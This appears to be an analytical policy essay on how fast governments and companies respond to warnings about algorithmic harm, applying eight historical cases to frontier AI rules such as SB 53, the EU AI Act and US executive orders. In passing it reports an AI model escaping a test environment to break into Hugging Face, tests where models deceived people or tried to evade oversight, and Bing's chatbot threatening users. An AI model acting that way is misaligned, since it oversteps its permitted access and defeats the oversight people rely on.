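Most of these whistleblowers did not reveal the fraud. According to ASU Now's *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017), 135 of the 148 in the final sample came forward after the government had started asking questions, and 13 came forward before. The Instagram case had both kinds. Frances Haugen leaked documents before the states began to investigate, and Arturo Béjar testified at their trial.

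The fraud research covers only cases in which the government took action, so it cannot show how many whistleblowers were ignored. Fraud is plainly illegal, and the regulators who pursue it can demand records, but an insider at Facebook who had published proof about Myanmar in 2015 would have had no such regulator to take it to.

Many insiders never speak up. Officials and other experts interviewed for *Protections for Whistleblowers*, a report by Congress's auditing agency, GAO, said that trust encourages people to come forward and that fear of retaliation may stop them. Agencies also described nondisclosure agreements as an obstacle.

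Supporters of whistleblowers sometimes claim more influence for them than the dates support. The Whistleblowing International Network's notice *AIWI Publishes AI & Tech Whistleblower Case Studies* (2026) credits one insider's testimony with shaping both the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. If this means Haugen's testimony, it came ten months after the European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020. Her testimony therefore did not prompt the proposal, though it may have influenced the final text or made the law easier to pass.

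### How rule-makers use research

When a US agency asks for public comments, researchers can submit their work. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analyzed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from civil society groups contained 2.3 times as many citations as comments from businesses, and university comments cited research articles about eight times as often as business comments did. Companies mostly cited websites. These findings give little support to the idea that industry overwhelms regulators with technical evidence in public comments, though companies can also lobby officials in private.

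Supplying evidence is easier than changing a rule. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. The study's author argues that agencies discuss comments partly to protect the rule in court. The rule that ended the effects test fits this account, since the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau answered its critics' main arguments without changing the rule's substance.

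In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency staff, respondents preferred comments that contained data and technical recommendations. But another study covered by Tran and colleagues found that only 5% of the papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks were cited by both political sides. Better evidence of racial gaps in lending may therefore persuade people who already want to act and never reach the others.

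*Regulating AI* (2026) repeats the criticism that researchers who study how people use computers tend to get involved in policy only after a harm has become obvious. By then a company may depend on the system, as Collingridge predicted.

### Eight features, with a case for and a case against

None of the usual explanations for why a warning succeeds holds in every case.

| Feature of the warning | A case in favor | A case against |
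|---|---|---|
| Others can repeat the demonstration | Facebook promised to change its ad menu 14 days after ProPublica's test | Anyone who read Burmese could see the hateful posts, and Facebook took over four years |
| It names the system's owner | The named facial recognition companies fixed most of the gap within months | Fair Trials objected to a whole class of systems and won a partial ban |
| It draws on internal documents | The states used Meta's research to argue that it had deceived the public | Facebook's documents have won the Rohingya no compensation |
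| The harm breaks an existing law | Britain's regulator issued an order about the Gangs Matrix in 13 months | The effects test was in force for 49 years and no federal rule limited scores |
| Victims are sympathetic and organized | Los Angeles ended LASER 11 months after campaigners' report | YouTube acted fastest of all, with no organized victims |
| The remedy is cheap | YouTube demoted less than 1% of its videos | Facebook could easily afford 60 Burmese-speaking reviewers |
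| A focusing event occurs | Meta paused its app for children 13 days after the leak | Los Angeles dropped PredPol before the protests of 2020 |
| The evidence is strong | Los Angeles ended LASER four weeks after a review found bad data | Chicago kept its list for three years after RAND found no benefit |

Three of these features are fairly easy to judge for every row of the first table. Below, "cheap" means the owner could make the change without giving up much money or anything it considered essential. "Law in use" means a regulator or plaintiff was already applying an existing law to the harm, or did so during the dispute.

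| Case, fastest first | Total delay | Cheap remedy | Repeatable by outsiders | Law in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 1 year, 3 months | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chicago's list | 3 years, 2 months | Yes | No | No |
| Housing ads: targeting | 3 years, 2 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PredPol in Los Angeles | 3 years, 6 months | Yes | Yes | No |
| Access to credit scores (US) | 3 years, 8 months | Yes | Yes | No |
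| Housing ads: delivery | 4 years, 5 months | No | Yes | Yes |
| Facebook in Myanmar | 4 years, 7 months | Yes | Yes | No |
| London's Gangs Matrix | 6 years, 4 months | No | No | Yes |
| Instagram | 6 years, 10 months + | No | No | Yes |
| Unequal credit scores | 44 years + | No | No | Yes |

Of the features compared, a cheap remedy best matches the order of the delays. The five fastest changes all cost the owner little, and Myanmar is the only slow case where the remedy was also cheap. The people who would have benefited there lived in a country that brought Facebook little income and had no power over the company. A low cost apparently helps only if somebody important wants the change or the owner fears bad publicity.

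Warnings that outsiders could check were also generally answered sooner, but this feature is hard to separate from the first. The two columns agree in eight of the ten rows. They differ for Chicago, where the city changed course without a repeatable test, and for ad delivery, where researchers could repeat the test and Facebook had a lot to lose. Those two rows suggest that how much the recipient had to lose mattered more than whether outsiders could check the warning, but two rows are thin evidence.

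The last column shows that the cases in which somebody used an existing law were mostly the slow ones. This is probably because, as with the courts in Johnson and colleagues' study, people turn to the law when the owner refuses to act, and owners refuse when they would lose something by changing. Legal action still achieved things that publicity alone had not. Facebook changed how it delivered housing ads only under a settlement, and the states won limits that Meta had not offered.

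The law also has to fit the harm. In both the Gangs Matrix and Instagram cases, the remedy addressed the legal claim but left part of the original complaint unresolved.

Strong evidence did not reliably go with quick action. YouTube changed its recommendations within 15 months on evidence that researchers still dispute, while the Federal Reserve's large study led to no federal limit on credit scores. This is partly because each delay is measured from the first warning and good evidence takes years to collect, so longer disputes usually have better evidence by the end. A fairer test would grade only the evidence available on the day of the warning. By that test, ProPublica's single ad was strong evidence because it proved exactly what ProPublica claimed, and Capon's article about credit scores was weak because nobody yet had the data.

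Focusing events prompt action but do not resolve the issue. The Instagram leak led to a state investigation within two months, but the settlement took almost five years. In Myanmar, more than seven months passed between the start of the army's campaign and Zuckerberg's plan.

Naming the owner seems useful mainly because it gives someone a reason to reply. The message may still not reach anyone with the power to help, as the activists in Myanmar found. The problem persists in the AI industry. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 AI companies had no established channel for reports of security flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Policies that did mention AI flaws often excluded harmful output.

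### What so few cases can show

The counterexamples in the table show that none of the eight features is always necessary or always sufficient for action. Estimating how much a feature raises the chance of action would take much more evidence.

The column on cheap remedies shows how easily a small table can mislead. If the cost of a remedy had no connection with the delay, the four expensive cases would fall this close to the bottom of the ten, or closer, in only 2 of the 210 possible arrangements. That is about 1% of the time, which looks convincing by the usual standards of statistics.

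There are several reasons not to believe this result. With eight features to try, the chance that at least one would do this well by luck is about 8%, rather than 1%. In two pairs of rows, both rows come from the same case, so they are not independent. The judgments about cost were made with the delays already known, and a remedy tends to look cheap once the owner has adopted it. London's remedy could be classed as cheap or costly, since closing a database costs little but the police considered theirs essential. If it is classed as cheap, the 1% rises to more than 3%.

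Johnson and colleagues' 40 cases reduce the problem of small numbers, but they too chose well-documented disputes and looked for explanations after learning how each one ended. Both sets of cases can suggest which features went with quick action, but they cannot be used to predict, even roughly, what will happen to the next warning.

### A dataset that would do better

A better study would start with warnings and track what happened after each one. It could draw on the 341 academic audits that Birhane and colleagues collected, complaints to regulators, and a random sample of entries from the incident databases. These warnings should be included because most will be obscure and some will be wrong.

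Two people would then grade each warning on features such as the cost of the remedy, using only documents that existed on the day of the warning and without knowing what happened next. Others would record when the owner and the government responded, and whether either later reversed its response. Companies would have to share some of their internal files. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that most AI audits are internal, so the public does not always hear about them. In those cases, a company may have fixed a problem before anyone outside noticed.

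Researchers can include unanswered warnings in the analysis by comparing the share that owners act on each year. Suppose they follow 100 warnings with cheap remedies and 100 with expensive ones. In the first year, owners act on 30 of the cheap group and 15 of the expensive group. In the second year, the researchers count only the warnings that are still unanswered. Owners act on 21 of the remaining 70 in the cheap group, again 30%, and on 13 of the remaining 85 in the expensive group, about 15%. The yearly rate is about twice as high for cheap remedies. A warning that owners ignore for ten years is counted in all ten, and researchers don't have to guess how long it will remain unanswered.

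A study would need about 65 answered warnings, half of them with the feature, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. It would need several times as many to separate eight features that tend to occur together. Collecting that many would take a lot of work, but published audits alone number in the hundreds.

Even this would not prove that a feature caused the response, because critics choose their targets and methods. Auditors could test the effect of one feature, naming companies in public, with a randomized experiment. A team that tests 40 companies could tell all of them their results in private, publicly name 20 chosen at random, and test everyone again six months later. The difference between the two groups would show what naming adds to a private warning, which the comparison with Amazon and Kairos could not. But customers of the other 20 would unknowingly go on using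 a faulty product for those six months, so the method is suitable only for harms where that delay is acceptable.

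## What the record implies for warnings about advanced AI

Researchers, employees and company heads now warn about frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others build. Critics fear that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or that its developer could lose control of it. The worst of these harms have not happened. Governments have responded to some of the warnings sooner than they did in most of the eight cases, but many of their measures were voluntary or narrow, and one rule lasted only 15 months.

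### Warnings and responses since 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement named no system and did not explain how AI might cause extinction. It counts as a forerunner under the rules applied to the eight cases, like Harcourt's book on profiling, so delays measured from it are only rough.

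Five months later President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but in June 2026 he signed an order that again sought to let the government examine powerful models before release. A draft proposed a 90-day review, which the final version cut to 30 days after industry pushback, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

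In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that the signers objected to broad confidentiality agreements. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. One signer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to promise never to criticize the company, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

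California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that has applied since January 2026. The law requires developers of the largest models to produce safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-model laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

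In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act gave the European Commission power to fine developers from August 2026.

The first warning that fully meets the rules used for the eight cases came from a developer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had hacking abilities that posed serious risks. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, traces Trump's June order to that announcement and reports that the government also applied export controls in June that forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and another model, Fable, from public access. The delay was about two months, shorter than in any of the eight cases. Anthropic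 disclosed the evidence willingly, and officials could use an existing legal power. The rest of the response was weaker. The administration reportedly finished a framework for the reviews in August, but it is voluntary and unpublished.

In July 2026, an OpenAI model being tested for its hacking ability escaped the test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That September, Governor Newsom ordered California agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On November 18, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's next steps toward mandatory safety standards.

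Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on September 29. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no deadlines until the White House announced them on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

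| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement to Biden's order | May – October 2023 | 5 months |
| Biden's order to its revocation | October 2023 – January 2025 | 1 year, 3 months |
| Extinction statement to EU duties | May 2023 – August 2025 | 2 years, 2 months |
| Employees' letter to California's whistleblower rules | June 2024 – January 2026 | 1 year, 7 months |
| Mythos announcement to Trump's order | April – June 2026 | 2 months |
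| Hugging Face incident to Newsom's order | July – September 2026 | 2 months |

Not all of these responses resulted from the warnings in the table. For example, the European Commission proposed the AI Act two years before the extinction statement.

### What carries over from the eight cases

Companies again hold most of the evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an index that scored major developers on openness in 2024. They averaged 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models after release. Companies also have a commercial reason to release models quickly, just as Facebook had one for ranking posts by engagement.

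People dispute the causes of harm here too. If someone uses a chatbot while planning an attack, critics can ask whether a search engine would have helped as much. Bommasani and colleagues call the risk a model adds beyond existing tools its marginal risk, and recommend that policymakers focus on it. Like Instagram's effect on a teenager, it is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without the technology.

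The gravest harms that advanced AI might cause, such as human extinction, are forecasts, so nobody can show them to a regulator. With earlier algorithmic harms, the Rohingya could describe what had happened to them, and ProPublica could show a reporter's screen. Tests have found AI models that deceived people or tried to get around oversight, but experts disagree about what these results mean for future systems.

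The second difference is that developers often issue the warnings themselves. In half of the eight cases, recognition took longer than any other stage. A developer that publishes a warning about its own model acknowledges the problem on the same day, so any delay comes from deciding what to do. A developer's warning is also harder to interpret. It may be credible because it could cost the company sales, or the company may be using it to advertise how powerful the product is. Large developers might also welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

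AI models also change faster than the software in most of these cases. Chicago's police answered a study of the first version of their list by pointing to the fifth version. If a developer releases a major model every six months, a policy response that takes four years will arrive eight models later. A rule written for one model's particular fault could be useless by then, but a duty to test every new model would still apply.

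### Four years against two forecasts

The median delay in the eight cases was about four years. Whether that is too slow for advanced AI depends partly on how fast the technology develops, and informed people disagree about this. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation.

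Suppose someone gives a specific warning in December 2026, and the response takes as long as it did in one of the earlier cases.

| Delay as long as | Response takes effect | Patel's 2030 | Erdil's 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (1 year, 3 months) | March 2028 | In time | In time |
| The median (about 4 years) | December 2030 | At about the same time or too late | In time |
| Instagram (at least 6 years, 10 months) | October 2033 or later | Too late | In time, unless it is much longer |
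| Unequal credit scores (at least 44 years) | 2070 or later | Too late | Too late |

Erdil's forecast would leave time for three median delays in a row, enough for a government to try a rule, find that it did not work and replace it, while Patel's would leave time for less than one. But Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself beyond any human expert before 2029, so even on his view a four-year response has about a one in five chance of coming too late.

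The comparison is limited because the two forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, not when it will cause serious harm, which could come well before or after either date. The comparison also depends on the starting date. A four-year delay counted from the extinction statement would end in May 2027, and some responses have already arrived. But warnings about the particular faults of a model that did not yet exist in 2023 could only come later.

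### Demands for proof

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that such a high standard can stop governments from getting the evidence they say they need.

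Part of their argument is that the available evidence is lopsided. Companies publish what suits them. In 2023, for instance, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft never issued a public report on why. Researchers also study the harms that are easiest to measure, and a dangerous technology can look safe for a long time. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If each launch had a 10% chance of disaster, nine in a row would still succeed about 39% of the time (0.9⁹), so a clean record that short gives little information about rare failures.

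Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They print three passages without naming the speakers and ask readers to guess which concern AI. The passages come from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the 2024 letter to Newsom. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, wrote, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

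According to the California report, an American Cancer Society study had found by 1954 that smokers had a 52% higher death rate. That year tobacco companies paid for public statements stressing the uncertainty while privately funding research that confirmed the danger. The government formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, and cigarette packs carried a mild warning from 1966. The large settlement with the states came in 1998, 44 years after the study. Weaker federal rules overrode those of states that had tried to respond more forcefully.

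A similar reversal could happen with AI. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override them, but it would impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Whether a resulting law would be a reversal depends on which of these terms it includes.

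The energy industry's record is a closer match to AI than the tobacco industry's, because energy researchers predicted damage that had mostly not yet occurred. In 1968, a report for the American Petroleum Institute warned that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. Early in 1980, a scientist told an industry task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, the institute published a booklet that played down the risk.

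These histories show that companies can misuse the demand for proof, but not that everyone who demands it today is doing so. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not assume AI companies share the oil and tobacco companies' motives. People who fear extinction from AI also have a forecast and some test results, not the counts of deaths that tobacco's critics had. The oil and tobacco examples come from a list of warnings that proved right, as do those in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons*.

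Casper and colleagues' more useful contribution is to distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule that would produce better evidence.

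They list 15 goals for such rules, including registering large models with the government, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, the European Union fully met nine of the 15 in February 2025, and the United States met one. Written records are central to the plan. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because a plaintiff may later find the document. Meta's experience with its Instagram research must have reinforced that advice. If the law required every developer to keep such records, a company would gain less by staying ignorant.

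### Early windows

Bommasani and colleagues, whom Newsom had asked for advice, add that acting gets harder with time. Their main example is the internet, which was designed for a small community of people who trusted one another. By 1976 researchers were writing about computer crime and the difficulty of securing existing systems. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and within a day it disabled or slowed 5–10% of them. Prosecutors convicted the student, but policymakers dealt with single incidents and left the underlying weaknesses alone. By the time the network became commercial, the flaws were too deeply built in to remove.

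This is the second half of the Collingridge dilemma. The example does not settle the first half, because it is far from clear that officials in the 1970s could have written security rules that suited the later internet. A strict rule might also have prevented some of what made the network useful. Bommasani and colleagues accept that policymakers are uncertain, and mostly recommend measures that would produce information: public disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protection and reports of harmful incidents.

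Their report had an unusually quick effect. They published it on June 17, 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 that September. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) traces the law's approach to the report. Under this approach, developers design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies check the claims. The sequence fits Cairney's point that a solution has to be ready before the opportunity comes. It also helped that Newsom had asked for the report himself.

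### The case for waiting

Some warnings about AI have been false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It released the full model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, but if governments had responded to the same warning by requiring licenses for text generators, researchers and small companies might have had to comply with the rule for years after the fear had passed.

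Rules written too early can also fail to cover the models they were meant to regulate. Many AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. In two years, developers could match a model that just reaches the threshold today using about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a ninth of the threshold, and the law would not apply to their model. Casper and colleagues concede that computation is a poor measure of danger but defend it as the only practical one until government agencies can test models well. The California report recommends a way to update such thresholds, which helps only if officials use it promptly.

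The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest argument against drastic measures. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), quoted by Casper and colleagues, they call estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe meaningless because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. It argues that an invention changes society only after people build useful products from it and organizations rearrange their work around those products. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, with safety rules and caution slowing adoption most where mistakes are dangerous, such as in hospitals. They therefore think institutions will have time to learn from mistakes. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by improving defenses against hacking, than restrict who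 may build powerful models. They argue that restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies and leave everyone more exposed if one of those companies failed.

Supporters of early action can reasonably reply that slow adoption protects people only from harms that require adoption, and hacking does not. A hospital may take ten years to rely on AI, but one person with a capable model can attack it tomorrow. Singer and colleagues note that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have since been documented, including models finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders get the same models and can find the flaws first. Whether attackers or defenders gain more is an empirical question, and the answer may differ by type of system.

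The eight cases are mixed evidence for the normal-technology view. All eight involve ordinary technologies that spread through existing companies and agencies, and institutions eventually responded to most of the warnings. But they responded slowly, and in Myanmar the response came after the army's campaign against the Rohingya, which shows that a normal technology can do irreversible harm while institutions are still learning.

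The dispute over probabilities matters less for cheap rules than for expensive ones. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and a rule would certainly prevent it. A reporting rule that costs the industry $20 million is then worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.2%. A ban that costs $5 billion is worthwhile only if the chance is above 50%. Nobody can say with confidence whether the chance is 1% or 20%, but at either figure the reporting rule is worthwhile and the ban is not. Real reporting rules prevent disasters far less reliably, so their break-even point is higher. For extinction, the result also depends on how one values an unlimited loss, so this arithmetic is not much help.

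The camps are closer on disclosure than their rhetoric suggests. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* opposes rules based on hypothetical harms and praises SB 53 for relying on disclosure and incident reports. Rishi Bommasani was the lead author of an article that Casper and colleagues criticize for demanding too much evidence and for leaving out some authors' industry ties. A year later, he was a lead writer of the California report, which recommends many of the measures that Casper and colleagues want.

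### Which features the warnings have

The table applies the eight features compared in the previous section to warnings about advanced AI.

| Feature | Do these warnings have it? | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap remedy | Yes for disclosure, no for delaying or withholding a model | Asking for information first |
| Others can repeat the demonstration | Seldom before a model's release | Auditor access |
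| Names the owner | Not the 2023 statement, but the Mythos warning did | Incident reports |
| Internal documents | Sometimes, at the employee's own risk | Protected disclosure |
| Breaks an existing law | Mostly not | Thresholds agreed in advance |
| Organized victims | Not for harms that are still forecasts | Nothing before the harm |
| Focusing event | Yes, since July 2026 | Nobody can plan one |
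| Strong evidence | For hacking, but not for extinction | Incident reports and audits |

In the eight cases, a cheap remedy was the factor most closely associated with a quick response, and the record on advanced AI looks similar so far. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and signed a law based mainly on disclosure. The federal review period shrank from 90 days to 30. If this pattern holds, governments will adopt reporting rules fairly quickly but take much longer to adopt any measure that keeps a valuable model off the market. The export controls on Mythos are an exception, which suggests that a government can impose an expensive remedy within weeks when it sees a threat to national security.

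The Hugging Face incident also affected what companies wanted. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen the law a month after the incident. But a focusing event seldom settles an issue by itself, as the Instagram leak showed. The other features depend on rules that can last after the publicity fades.

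#### Incident reports

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the threshold. Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury.

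A reporting rule limited to injuries sets too high a threshold for a system intended to give early warning. Suppose a fault causes 50 harmless break-ins for each one that hurts somebody. Under such a rule, officials would miss an average of 50 chances to learn of the fault before receiving their first report. A lower threshold would produce more reports, some of them trivial, and officials would need staff to sort them. Singer and colleagues list better reporting of serious incidents among the improvements California still needs.

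#### Auditor access

Outsiders could test Facebook's advertising by buying ads, but they cannot buy access to a model that a company uses only internally. An auditor with access could repeat the company's tests and run others. The White House accord provides for auditors, but it is voluntary, and the companies hire the auditors themselves. HireVue's audit showed what can go wrong when the client sets the limits of the review. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the accord also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

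The companies' planned controls address what happened at Hugging Face. One purpose is "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could check that fairly directly if the company grants enough access.

Two California laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 go further, but their deadlines are years away. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to designate independent organizations to assess frontier models (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. The effect delay is therefore up to two years and four months, longer than in any of the eight cases. A House bill introduced in July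 2026 also proposes audits (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

#### Protected disclosure

An employee may know about a danger long before an auditor does. LaCasse reports that a bipartisan Senate bill was largely motivated by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who feared that self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. Senators were discussing the bill publicly within days. A resignation can start a debate, but showing what a company knew takes documents, like those Frances Haugen disclosed about Instagram.

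SB 53 gives limited protection to employees who disclose such evidence. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it protects a safety disclosure only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who notices a flaw in a model's test environment can rarely know in advance whether it could cause that much harm. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies for protection.

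Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would set a lower bar by protecting employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Federal employees have worked under that standard for decades. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The bipartisan House draft also contains protections. All three were still proposals in late August 2026, more than two years after the employees' letter. Even a good law will leave some cases unresolved, because an employer can usually give another reason for firing someone.

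#### Thresholds agreed in advance

In four of the ten rows covering the eight cases, the decision was the longest stage. A company can shorten this stage by deciding in advance which test results will trigger which actions. The California report describes an example from Anthropic, whose policy required stronger safeguards for models able to help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. In February 2025 the company saw a substantial probability that its next model would need these safeguards. In May it added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It acted within three months and without proof of danger because it had already decided, in its policy, how much doubt was enough.

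One success by one company does not show that such policies will hold when a company has more to lose. Anthropic could keep selling the model with safeguards, but a threshold that required it to cancel a release would be a much harder test.

SB 53 gives these promises some legal force, because a developer can now break the law by ignoring its own published framework. As with Meta's statements about Instagram, nobody has to prove that the product injured someone. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the accusation as a possible breach of SB 53.

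The episode also illustrates a weakness that ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) identified a year earlier. California has no systematic way to check whether developers comply, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and an attorney general who suspects a violation. In this case, an outside group noticed the missing assessments. Holding companies to their own promises may also encourage them to promise less. Under SB 53, a developer can weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
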